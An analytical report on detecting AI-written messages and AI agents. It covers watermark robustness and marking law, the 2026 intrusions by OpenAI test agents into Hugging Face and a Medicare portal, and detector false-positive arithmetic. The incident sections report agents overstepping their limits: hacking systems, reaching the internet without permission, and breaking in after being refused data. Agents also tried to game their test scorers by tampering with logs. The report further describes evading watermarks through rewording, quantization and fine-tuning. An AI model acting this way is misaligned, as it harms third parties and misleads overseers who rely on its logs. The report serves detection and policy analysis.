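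That is little reassurance for anyone relying on screening. An operator can draft a message with a leading closed model and use a small local one only to reword it, which takes far less ability than writing it. An operator with money can also rent servers to run one of the large open models. With a lag of four to eight months, if a new closed model proves worryingly persuasive, an unmarked model of similar general ability will probably be available within a year. None of these indexes measures persuasion, so the lag in persuasiveness could be shorter or longer.

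### Building the mark into the weights

Researchers have tried to put the watermark in the weights, so that the model produces it regardless of which code picks the tokens. Some train a model to imitate watermarked text, and others edit the weights directly. These watermarks work while the model is unchanged, but people routinely quantize open models (store the weights less precisely to save memory), prune them, merge them with other models, or train them further for a particular job.

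*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that the existing schemes were not durable, although quantization weakened them little. *MarkTune* (2025) found a larger effect from quantization. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text, the detection rate for its own watermark fell from 96% to 75% after quantization and to 58% after model merging. The quality of the text hardly changed, so a user would have no reason to notice that the watermark had weakened.

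Further training damages watermarks most consistently. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its watermark was detectable in 43% of texts after a short round of training on mathematics and in 17% after a longer one, compared with 22% and 8% for the best rival scheme. *OpenStamp* (2026) found that every watermark it tested weakened as training continued, though its own weakened least. It also mentions earlier evidence that a watermark can stay strong in general text but fade when the model follows instructions, which is most of what an agent does.

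These studies used models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and a watermark might be more or less durable in a model with trillions. A better method would also not help with the unmarked models that people have already downloaded.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that Cobalt says took effect on 27 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray.

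The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and the law sets no minimum detection rate. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) concludes that no single method meets all the requirements. A signed note in a file's metadata is hard to forge, but it is easy to remove, and plain text has no place for it. A watermark is harder to remove, so someone can change a few words of a harmless marked text to make it say something vile, and the test will still attribute it to the AI company.

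On 10 June 2026, the Commission finalised a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* counts about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jones Day (2026) reports that signatories must use at least two kinds of marking where necessary and give outsiders tools to check for the marks. The code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text under 200 tokens, so it exempts most chat messages and many emails. Article 50(2) itself exempts AI that only helps with standard editing, and the Commission's guidelines exclude source code.

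A draft of the code also allowed companies to keep a log of their output where marks are unreliable, according to Mondaq. Anyone could then check whether a text matches the log, which would work better than a watermark for short messages. But the company would have to keep what its users generate, including private correspondence.

The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its rules, but not from Article 50. The duty falls on whoever provides a system, so a company that builds a chatbot on a downloaded model and offers it in the EU has to mark the chatbot's text. Article 50 does not directly bind the developer who published the weights, though Tech Policy Press notes that such developers may sign the code of practice voluntarily. JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* reports that an early version of the code suggested that they build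 marks into the weights to make compliance easier for others. Puccetti recommends the same approach for open models, even though such marks are weak after further training.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on more parties. Companies that offer AI generation to the public must add both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and tell readers when content is AI-generated or when they suspect it is. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. Someone who runs an open model privately offers no service to the public, so they don't have to build marks into it, but they must still declare the text when they post it on a platform. If they don't, the platform has to detect that the text is AI-generated itself.

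### Hosts, hardware and receiving services

Lawmakers could put duties on the companies that host open models. The largest models need expensive servers, so most people use them through a hosting company. That company controls the sampling code, so it can add a watermark and keep records, as OpenAI or Anthropic can. A company that only rents out machines doesn't normally see what its customers run on them, and would have to inspect their work to enforce a marking rule. Websites that distribute weights could refuse unmarked models, but people can copy the files elsewhere. Duties on hosts would therefore work reasonably well for the most capable open models but would hardly affect small ones run on home computers.

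Hardware attestation might extend the control to home computers. A secure chip in a graphics card could sign a statement that the card is running approved software with its watermark switched on. Phones already use a similar form of attestation under Privacy Pass. But this helps only people who want to prove that they mark their text. Evaders could keep using the cards they already own unless websites refused messages from every computer without the chip. Such a rule would face the main objection to Google's Web Environment Integrity, that owners of old or unusual machines would also lose access. Even then, someone could generate a message on an old computer and type it into a new one.

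A service that receives a message could check it however the sender produced it, but it needs AI companies' help to look for watermarks. Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) shows how little an outsider can learn without the watermark's key. He had Claude copy out strings of digits and then choose one of four words, because a watermark should make the choice depend on the digits. In ten set-ups, the published test found no sign of a watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test found that the choice depended strongly on the digits, but Claude refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had fixed beforehand. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about the same size.

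The code's detection tools should help with this, but access is still limited. Anthropic announced in August that it would soon offer a detection service. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and OpenAI is starting by giving access to researchers. Each company has its own key, so a receiving service has to run a separate test for each. If ten tests each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked messages, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A stricter threshold would reduce these false positives but miss more of the shorter watermarked texts.

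Puccetti suggests a central verifier that would pass a text to every participating company and report whether any of them recognised it. This would be convenient for a newspaper checking an article, but using it to find out whether anyone was entitled to read a private message would mean first sending that message to all the large AI companies.

A missing watermark is also weak evidence that a human wrote a message. Suppose that 20% of messages are machine-made, that half of those come from companies that mark their text, and that the test finds 80% of the marks and wrongly flags 1% of human messages. A message that passes still has about a 13% chance of being machine-made, down from 20%. The test will often flag ordinary customers of AI companies who have no reason to hide. A service that screened only marked messages would hold back a long letter that Claude had translated for a tenant,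 but deliver a message that a fraudster had generated with an open model on a home computer.

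## How agents were recognised in the incidents of 2026

Researchers testing a detector already know which visitors are agents, but the AI platform Hugging Face and Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, had no warning when agents run by OpenAI entered their systems in the summer of 2026. Somebody had to notice each intrusion, work out that an AI agent was responsible, and find out who ran it. Hugging Face did the first two itself, but learned who ran the agent only by exchanging information with OpenAI. Services Australia learned all three things from OpenAI, almost three months later.

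### How Hugging Face recognised an agent

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that AI developers share. Agents broke into part of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the company noticed the intrusion within five days.

Hugging Face's first alarm was about unauthorised access, not AI. The company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours rather than the usual days. Its later reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face recovered these from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used and matched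 them against its own platform's records.

Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole campaign, citing the many thousands of actions, the many short-lived sandboxes they came from, and software that seemed to be built on a framework for security research with agents. The conclusion was correct, but the company did not explain in its disclosure how it ruled out conventional attack scripts directed by a person. A large number of fast actions is good evidence of automation, but weaker evidence that a language model is choosing them.

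Hugging Face could not tell which model was involved. It might have been a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight model without safeguards.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines instead. A system that screened messages for dangerous content could obstruct investigators in the same way, because they have to quote the material they are investigating.

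Recognition also came too late to stop the worst of the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from a single machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They had probably done so before Hugging Face noticed anything. The company's analysis helped it clean up and warn others.

### How the trail led to OpenAI

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, dates this contact to 16 July.

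Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to a test of its models' hacking ability. The agents behind this alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among preserved files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the break-in. It had also found one of OpenAI's hostnames and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just linked to its agents.

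OpenAI identified itself nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face named no suspect in the announcement, and it is unclear whether it had already recognised the hostname as OpenAI's. OpenAI held stolen credentials but did not know that they came from this attack. The two companies combined their evidence only because OpenAI asked for help with what looked like a separate problem.

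Account records could have misled investigators. The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, so some of the agents' actions would have appeared under the names of those users, who were not involved. The outside storage account also belonged to somebody else, a customer of another company. A site that treats a valid login as proof of a human sender would have exempted both kinds of activity from screening.

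### Earlier alerts inside OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert about network scanning led responders to a hacking test that had been misusing an internal software service since the day before, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert led them to evidence that someone or something had taken over that service with administrator rights. OpenAI took the service offline and repaired the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

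Recognising the agents was easy here. OpenAI runs agents in this environment by design, so unexplained activity there probably comes from one, and in June the responders traced it to a particular test. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' message board. A developer can therefore know that its agents are misbehaving and still fail to warn outside organisations that the agents might reach.

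OpenAI had left off the guardrails used on its public products so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. It says those guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. That may be right, but OpenAI made this judgement afterwards, when it already knew what to look for.

Outsiders also checked part of OpenAI's account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. In a blog post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July. He adds that the agents tried to trick the software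 that scored their tests, including by trying to tamper with logs.

Those attempts are a reason to be cautious about using developers' logs as evidence, since a log that an agent can alter is hardly more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did. Shared credentials also make it harder to tell agents apart. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same login for the internal software service, so an entry under that login did not by itself show which run had made it. Giving each instance its own ID, as Chan and colleagues proposed, would help, provided that the agents could not read or copy one another's IDs.

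### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into a government statistics portal run by Services Australia. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), during an internal test in which OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent accessed both public and non-public files, but that none are believed to contain personal information.

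The agency did not notice the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese promised the investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. One likely reason is that there was much less to notice than at Hugging Face. Researchers routinely use the portal, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first sought ordinary statistics from it and broke in only after it was refused some information.

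OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in its own records, during a review of its agents' past behaviour that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. The review covered billions of test and training runs, and OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

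ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But the agency could have begun its own checks four weeks earlier if OpenAI had told it sooner. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

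The agent had also visited other Australian sites. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said its contacts with three of them, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". But according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare. Both accounts may be accurate, because a failed attempt can look like an ordinary visitor's mistake to someone reading the website's records, while the developer can read the agent's instructions and see what it was trying to obtain.

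### Who recognised the agents, and how long it took

| Case | Who first noticed | Who established that an AI agent was behind it | Main evidence | Time from the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research environment, from 26 June | OpenAI | OpenAI | A security alert that led to a known test | 1 day |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face recognised an agent, and OpenAI then established that it was its own | The volume and pattern of actions, then credentials, a hostname and a storage account known to both companies | At most 5 days to recognise an agent, and 9 days to trace it to OpenAI |
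| Medicare portal, 19 June (Australian time) | OpenAI | OpenAI | A review of records from past runs | Up to 54 days, and 83 days until OpenAI told the government |

Of the two outside organisations, only Hugging Face recognised the agent from its own evidence. It is a technology company that already used AI to monitor its systems, and the agents that attacked it left thousands of traces. Most websites have neither advantage, so the Medicare case is probably a better guide to what an ordinary site would notice when a single agent visits briefly. In both cases, establishing who ran the agent required the developer's records.

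The cases are also linked, because the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its old records. OpenAI connected that attack to its agents partly because Hugging Face had kept good evidence. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI might still have begun a review after its own alert of 19 July, but it would have had less reason to look for victims elsewhere. Most of the 54 days taken to find the Medicare case had passed before OpenAI had a reason to look, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly a developer could find such cases if it checked its logs routinely.

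### The cases nobody traced

These incidents are a biased sample because an intrusion becomes public only if somebody traces it. Cyprus Mail describes the Medicare breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but earlier agents may have done the same undetected. One of the two receiving organisations recognised the agent. Even if these were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true recognition rate would run from about 1% to 99%.

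The sample also leans towards agents that are easy to trace. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in each case, so it had searchable records of what the agents did. If a customer had run the agent through OpenAI's service, the company would probably have had the conversation and the account details, but not necessarily a record of everything the customer's own software did. If somebody runs a model at home and builds an agent on it, the developer has no log of what the agent does. Had the attacker in July been such an agent, Hugging Face could still have recognised it from its behaviour, but no developer would have found the stolen credentials in its own files and called four days later.

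A developer's logs help only if the developer checks them and reports what it finds. OpenAI disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour by its agents in the week before the Australian announcement, according to ITPro. More disclosures could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or only that companies are searching their records more thoroughly. They may also include many events that a website had little reason to notice, and Marles called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor".

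False alarms are also missing from the record. In each of these cases, the developer confirmed the suspicion that an agent was responsible. If a company blames an agent for an attack that a person carried out with ordinary scripts, no developer will find the attack in its logs, but the company may conclude that the agent ran on an open model. The attacker has no reason to correct the mistake. These incidents therefore show that people can sometimes recognise an agent, but a false positive rate cannot be calculated from them.

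## Calculating how many people would be flagged by mistake

A detector with a 1% false positive rate flags 1% of the human messages it checks. The share of its flags that are wrong can be much higher. If machine-made messages are rare, even a good detector can flag more human messages than machine-made ones.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Let *p* be the base rate (the share of messages that are machine-made), *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. Out of *N* messages, *Np* are machine-made and the detector flags *Nps* of them. The other *N*(1 − *p*) are human, and it flags *N*(1 − *p*)*f* of those. The share of flags that are correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), is therefore

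PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

As an illustration with invented inputs, take a service that carries 100 million messages a day and a detector with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01:

| Machine-made share of messages | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 million | 0.5 million | 99% |
| 10% | 9.5 million | 0.9 million | 91% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% |
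| 0.1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | about 1 million | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but from the first row to the last, false flags only double while correct flags fall by a factor of 5,000.

The same formula can be written with odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = *p* / (1 − *p*) · *s* / *f*.

Here *s*/*f* is 95, so a flag multiplies the odds that a message is machine-made by 95. That is strong evidence, but it raises odds of 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 105. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if *p* is above *f*/(*s* + *f*), or about 1% for this detector. In the 1% row, perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags only from 49% to 50%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 91%.

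Network security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the example of a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are attacks. Even if a detector catches every attack, its false positive rate must be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests and found that several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to the required rate.

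He also doubted that people would keep responding to the alarms. He took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that most would have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. No one had run such experiments in computer security. If message screeners behave like those operators, they would ignore the detector in the 1% row.

Axelsson's figure of two attacks a day was a guess, and AI traffic is more common than that in many places. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text, which would put an AI-text detector between the first two rows. Agents probably make little more than 1% of page requests, so an agent detector belongs in the third row or lower.

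### A measured rate in place of an invented one

On the long documents that Desai and colleagues tested, Pangram's sensitivity was 97% and its false positive rate was probably below about 0.03%. With those figures, the 1% row has 970,000 correct flags and at most about 30,000 false ones, so at least 97% of flags are correct. The 0.01% row has 9,700 correct flags and between zero and about 30,000 false ones, so the share of correct flags could be from 24% to 100%. To show that this share was at least 90%, testers would need to run about 280,000 human documents without a single false flag.

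Janga and Zhan tested the Binoculars detector on passages of 50 tokens, which are closer to chat messages. When set to flag 5% of human passages, it caught 22% of the AI ones. At a base rate of 1%, it would produce 220,000 correct flags a day and almost 5 million false ones, so only 4% of its flags would be right. Newer detectors seem to do much better on short text.

### When most agents identify themselves

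Attestation changes the mix of messages that the detector judges. Suppose that half of the 100 million messages come from AI systems, and that operators sign 49 million of those 50 million. The service can screen the signed messages without a detector. That leaves 1 million unsigned AI messages among 50 million human ones, a base rate of about 2%.

The illustrative detector would flag 950,000 of the undeclared messages and 500,000 human ones. Its flags would be right 66% of the time, compared with 99% before anyone signed. But an operator who avoids signing may also disguise the text, so the detector will probably catch fewer undeclared messages than its test results suggest. If it catches half, or 500,000, and still flags 500,000 human messages, only 50% of its flags will be right.

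The detector wrongly flags 500,000 human messages a day in every case, so people are no worse off. But as more operators sign, each flag becomes weaker evidence that a message came from an agent. A service that started blocking flagged messages automatically when 99% of flags were right would have to reconsider that policy, even if the detector had not got worse.

Credentials for people have the opposite effect. If 40 million of the 50 million human messages carried a personhood credential and the service exempted them, the detector would wrongly flag only 100,000 human messages, and 90% of its flags would be right. All of those wrongly flagged messages would come from people without credentials. Operators could also borrow credentials, and the detector would not check the messages they sent with them.

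### Finding AI messages is easier than finding dangerous ones

A correct flag shows only that a machine produced the message, and most machine-made messages are harmless. Suppose that 20% of the 100 million messages are machine-made and that 1 in 10,000 of those is dangerous, which makes 2,000 dangerous messages a day. The illustrative detector would flag 19 million machine-made messages and 800,000 human ones. About 96% of the flagged messages would be machine-made, but only 1,900 of them, or about 1 in 10,400, would be dangerous.

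The screener therefore needs another test, for content. If that test catches 90% of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will hold back 1,710 dangerous messages and about 198,000 harmless ones, around 8,000 of them from people. The company running the system could truthfully say that it identifies AI with 96% accuracy, although more than 99% of the messages it holds back are harmless. The system would also inspect 800,000 human messages a day that the rule was supposed to leave alone.

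### The dispute over scanning private messages in the EU

The European Union has been arguing about similar calculations since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law on scanning for child sexual abuse material, which critics call Chat Control. Interim rules adopted in July 2026 let companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 if the messages are not end-to-end encrypted, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In late November, negotiators still disagreed about whether the permanent law should allow scanning for new images and grooming, and whether scanning should be limited to specific suspects with a judge's approval. Their next meeting was due on 8 December.

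Global Village Space's *Controversial EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material* reports the critics' best-known calculation. WhatsApp carries about 140 billion messages a day, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 140 million false alarms a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replies that people made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, Microsoft's image-matching tool, and that the "false positive apocalypse has never materialized".

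Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different tests. PhotoDNA compares a numerical fingerprint of each image with those of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027%. If that rate is right, scanning that many items every year would produce about one false match every five years.

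New images have no fingerprint on file, so software has to judge what they show. The European Commission says that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". But precision is another name for positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate. Even with perfect sensitivity, both figures can hold only if about 9% of the scanned items are abuse material. At the rate Microsoft found, the same classifier would produce 9.6 million false flags, and about 0.3% of its flags would be correct. Microsoft may have missed a lot of new material, but even if there were ten times as much as it found, less than 3% of the flags would be correct.

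The figure for PhotoDNA is also uncertain. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* urges caution about an even lower claimed rate, below 1 in a trillion, because nobody has published the details. Google's reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that its image-matching tools flagged in the EU in 2023. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan 900 billion items to get 18 false matches, but it did not report how many it scanned. The comparison is rough because Google uses several tools, and some of the 18 may have correctly matched an image that was in the database by mistake. Such a mistake gets innocent pictures flagged however accurate the matching is.

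The interim rules, like earlier ones, require companies to report their errors, but companies have measured them differently. Google reported the share of flags that its reviewers rejected. Meta's error rate of 0.12% for 2024 was the share of removed or penalised items that it restored after an appeal, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully appealed. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless items scanned. A law on screening AI messages would have to specify which error rate to use.

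On 1 December 2026, more than 600 scientists repeated their objections in an open letter. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they said that nobody can yet build a reliable detector of new material or grooming "with error rates below a few percent". *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports false positive rates of 5–7% for research classifiers that a German cybercrime unit tested on seized material. The unit tuned them to miss as little as possible, so other settings might produce fewer false positives.

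Wilde also points out that the choice of whom to scan determines the base rate. This is a statistical argument for the European Parliament's position that scanning should be limited to suspects. A regime for AI messages could likewise scan only accounts that already looked suspicious. If 10% of those accounts' messages were machine-made, 91% of the illustrative detector's flags would be correct, but the regime would miss agents whose accounts hadn't already looked suspicious.

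Even a correct flag can lead to the wrong person. Wilde reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 because criminals had hijacked the suspects' accounts and posted abuse material from them. The detectors were right about the images, so these cases would not count towards a false positive rate. The same problem would arise in screening for AI agents if an agent posted from a stolen account and the service penalised the account's owner.

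### What one person could expect in a year

Now suppose that someone sends 40 messages a day and that the false positive rate is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. This is an illustrative rate, lower than any that researchers have demonstrated for short messages. In a year, the person would send 14,600 messages and could expect

14,600 × 0.0001 ≈ 1.5

false flags. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 77%. With a false positive rate of 1%, the person could expect 146 false flags a year, or one every two and a half days.

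But errors are unlikely to be independent, because a person's writing style, first language and device change little from one message to the next. In the TOEFL study, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. Image matching has a similar problem. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* found false matches much sooner than expected when it compared only photographs of faces, so a person who sends many portraits may face a higher than average risk of a false match.

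To see what clustering changes, take a million people who each send 40 messages a day. In one case, everyone has a false positive rate of 0.0001. In the other, 1% of people have a rate of 0.01 and the rest are never flagged, which gives the same average:

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors confined to 1% of people |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in a year | 1.46 million | 1.46 million |
| People flagged at least once in a year | about 768,000 | 10,000 |
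| Average number of flags for each of them | 1.9 | 146 |
| People flagged three or more times in a given week | about 4 | about 5,300 |

A service might suspend any account with three flags in a week. If errors were spread evenly, that rule would suspend about four innocent people out of a million each week. With clustered errors, it would suspend about 5,300, and many of the same people would be caught again the following week.

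An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the difference. If testers checked one message from each of 10,000 people, they could expect about one false flag in either case. They would have to check many messages from each person to find out whether some people are flagged repeatedly. The service could raise the threshold for flagging people who have won appeals, but that would also make it harder to detect an agent that later used one of their accounts.

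### Stricter thresholds and second tests

A stricter threshold might cut the illustrative detector's false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% and its sensitivity from 95% to 60%. At a base rate of 1%, false flags would fall from 990,000 to 9,900 a day, and 98% of flags would be correct. But the detector would miss 400,000 AI messages a day instead of 50,000.

Which threshold is better depends on what happens after a flag. If a false flag does harm *a* and a missed AI message does harm *b*, it is worth flagging a message when the probability that it is machine-made is above

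*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a flag only delays a message by a minute, a miss might be nine times as harmful as a false flag, and the service should flag anything with more than a 10% chance of being machine-made. If a flag closes someone's account, the reverse might be true, and the service should wait until it is 90% sure. The chance that a message is machine-made depends on the base rate, so a threshold that works on one service may be wrong for another.

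A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. At a base rate of 1%, the illustrative detector produces 950,000 correct flags and 990,000 false ones. An independent second test with the same error rates would confirm 902,500 of the correct flags and only 9,900 of the false ones, so 99% of the remaining flags would be right. If the second test were instead another text detector that erred on the same kinds of writing and repeated half of the first detector's false flags, 495,000 false flags would remain and only 65% of flags would be right. A service that had flagged a message for its wording would do better to check different evidence, such as how the sender typed it.

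Human reviewers can also act as the second test. Terre des Hommes' *We support the draft Regulation to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2023) expects a new EU centre to remove false positives before any report reaches the police. This would protect innocent people from investigation, but a reviewer would already have looked at their messages. At 30 seconds per message, reviewing the 1.94 million messages flagged in the first pass would require about 2,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, and about half of the messages they read would be from people.

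A message service could also wait to act until a sender had collected several flags. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting would protect people who are wrongly flagged only occasionally, but not the 1% in the clustered example, and an agent could finish its work before the service acted.

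### Estimating the AI share without judging anyone

Every calculation so far depends on the base rate, which a service can estimate without deciding whether any particular message is machine-made. If *q* is the share of all messages that the detector flags, then *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If the illustrative detector flags 5.7% of messages, the machine-made share is (0.057 − 0.01) / 0.94, or 5%. A random sample of 10,000 messages would be enough to estimate this share to within about half a percentage point, if the detector's error rates were known exactly. The software could report just the number of flags, so nobody would have to read the messages or learn who sent them. Visokay and colleagues used this kind of correction to estimate how many web pages contain AI text.

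The method works poorly when AI messages are very rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, the illustrative detector would flag 1.0094% of messages, almost all of them written by humans. If its true false positive rate were 0.99% instead of the assumed 1%, the formula would give a negative number of AI messages.

The sensitivity is harder to establish than the false positive rate. A service can measure false positives on messages from before language models were common, if people still write in much the same way. It has no comparable sample of messages from undetected agents. Wilde makes a similar objection to scanning for new abuse images, since nobody can assemble a representative sample of material that has never been identified. If the detector catches only 50% of AI messages because many are disguised, the same 5.7% flag rate implies that 9.6% of messages are machine-made.

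## Treating traffic that proves nothing

A service that accepts signatures from agents and credentials from people must still decide how to treat visitors who present neither. It can presume they are human and exempt them from screening, presume they are machines and screen them, or vary its treatment according to what they are trying to do. Like the burden of proof in court, a presumption determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty, so a service can treat a visitor as a machine even when the visitor is probably a person.

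### What a missing credential shows

Let *h* be the share of people who carry a personhood credential and *a* the share of agents that identify themselves. When a visitor offers no proof of either kind, the odds that the visitor is an agent change by a factor of

(1 − *a*) / (1 − *h*).

Suppose that 10,000 visitors include 100 agents, half of which sign their requests. If 5% of the people carry a credential, 50 agents and 9,405 people arrive with no proof, so about 1 in 190 visitors without proof is an agent. If 90% of the people carry one, about 1 in 21 is an agent. A site that treated every visitor without proof as a machine would then misclassify about 20 people for every agent it correctly identified.

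That might be acceptable for a large bank transfer, where a missed agent could easily do more than twenty times the harm of an unnecessary check, but it is much harder to justify for a private letter.

As more people obtain credentials, those without one look more suspicious, even though their behavior hasn't changed. If 99% of people in the example carried one, about a third of the unattested visitors would be agents. This could make a credential hard to refuse even if the service introduced it as optional.

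A platform can grade its restrictions by the harm an action could cause, instead of applying one presumption to all unproven traffic. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose that platforms restrict access only to address concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available. Their proposal concerns agents that have a user's permission, but the same test suits visitors who could be either human or automated. A forum could let anyone read, delay a new account's first posts, and ask for proof only before the account messages strangers.

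### The cost of each measure

| Measure | Cost to a person taken for an agent | Cost to a hidden agent |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | None | None |
| Slow down | A wait, or an error message | Little, if it uses many addresses or needs few messages |
| Challenge | Seconds for most people, exclusion for those who can't pass | A fraction of a cent to have someone else solve it |
| Screen | Loss of privacy, and perhaps a delay | Its message may be stopped, if the screener recognises the harm |
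| Limit to low-risk actions | No payments or messages to strangers, for example | It has to work within the limits or spread over many accounts |
| Refuse | Loss of the service | Loss of one account or address until it gets another |

Slowing visitors down works against software that needs volume, such as a password-testing tool, but does little against an agent that persuades one person over several weeks. Limiting risky actions works better for agents that buy or log in, because the service can match each limit to the damage an action could do. Screening is the only measure in the table that examines the content of messages, but it also takes away the privacy that the exemption for human communication was meant to protect.

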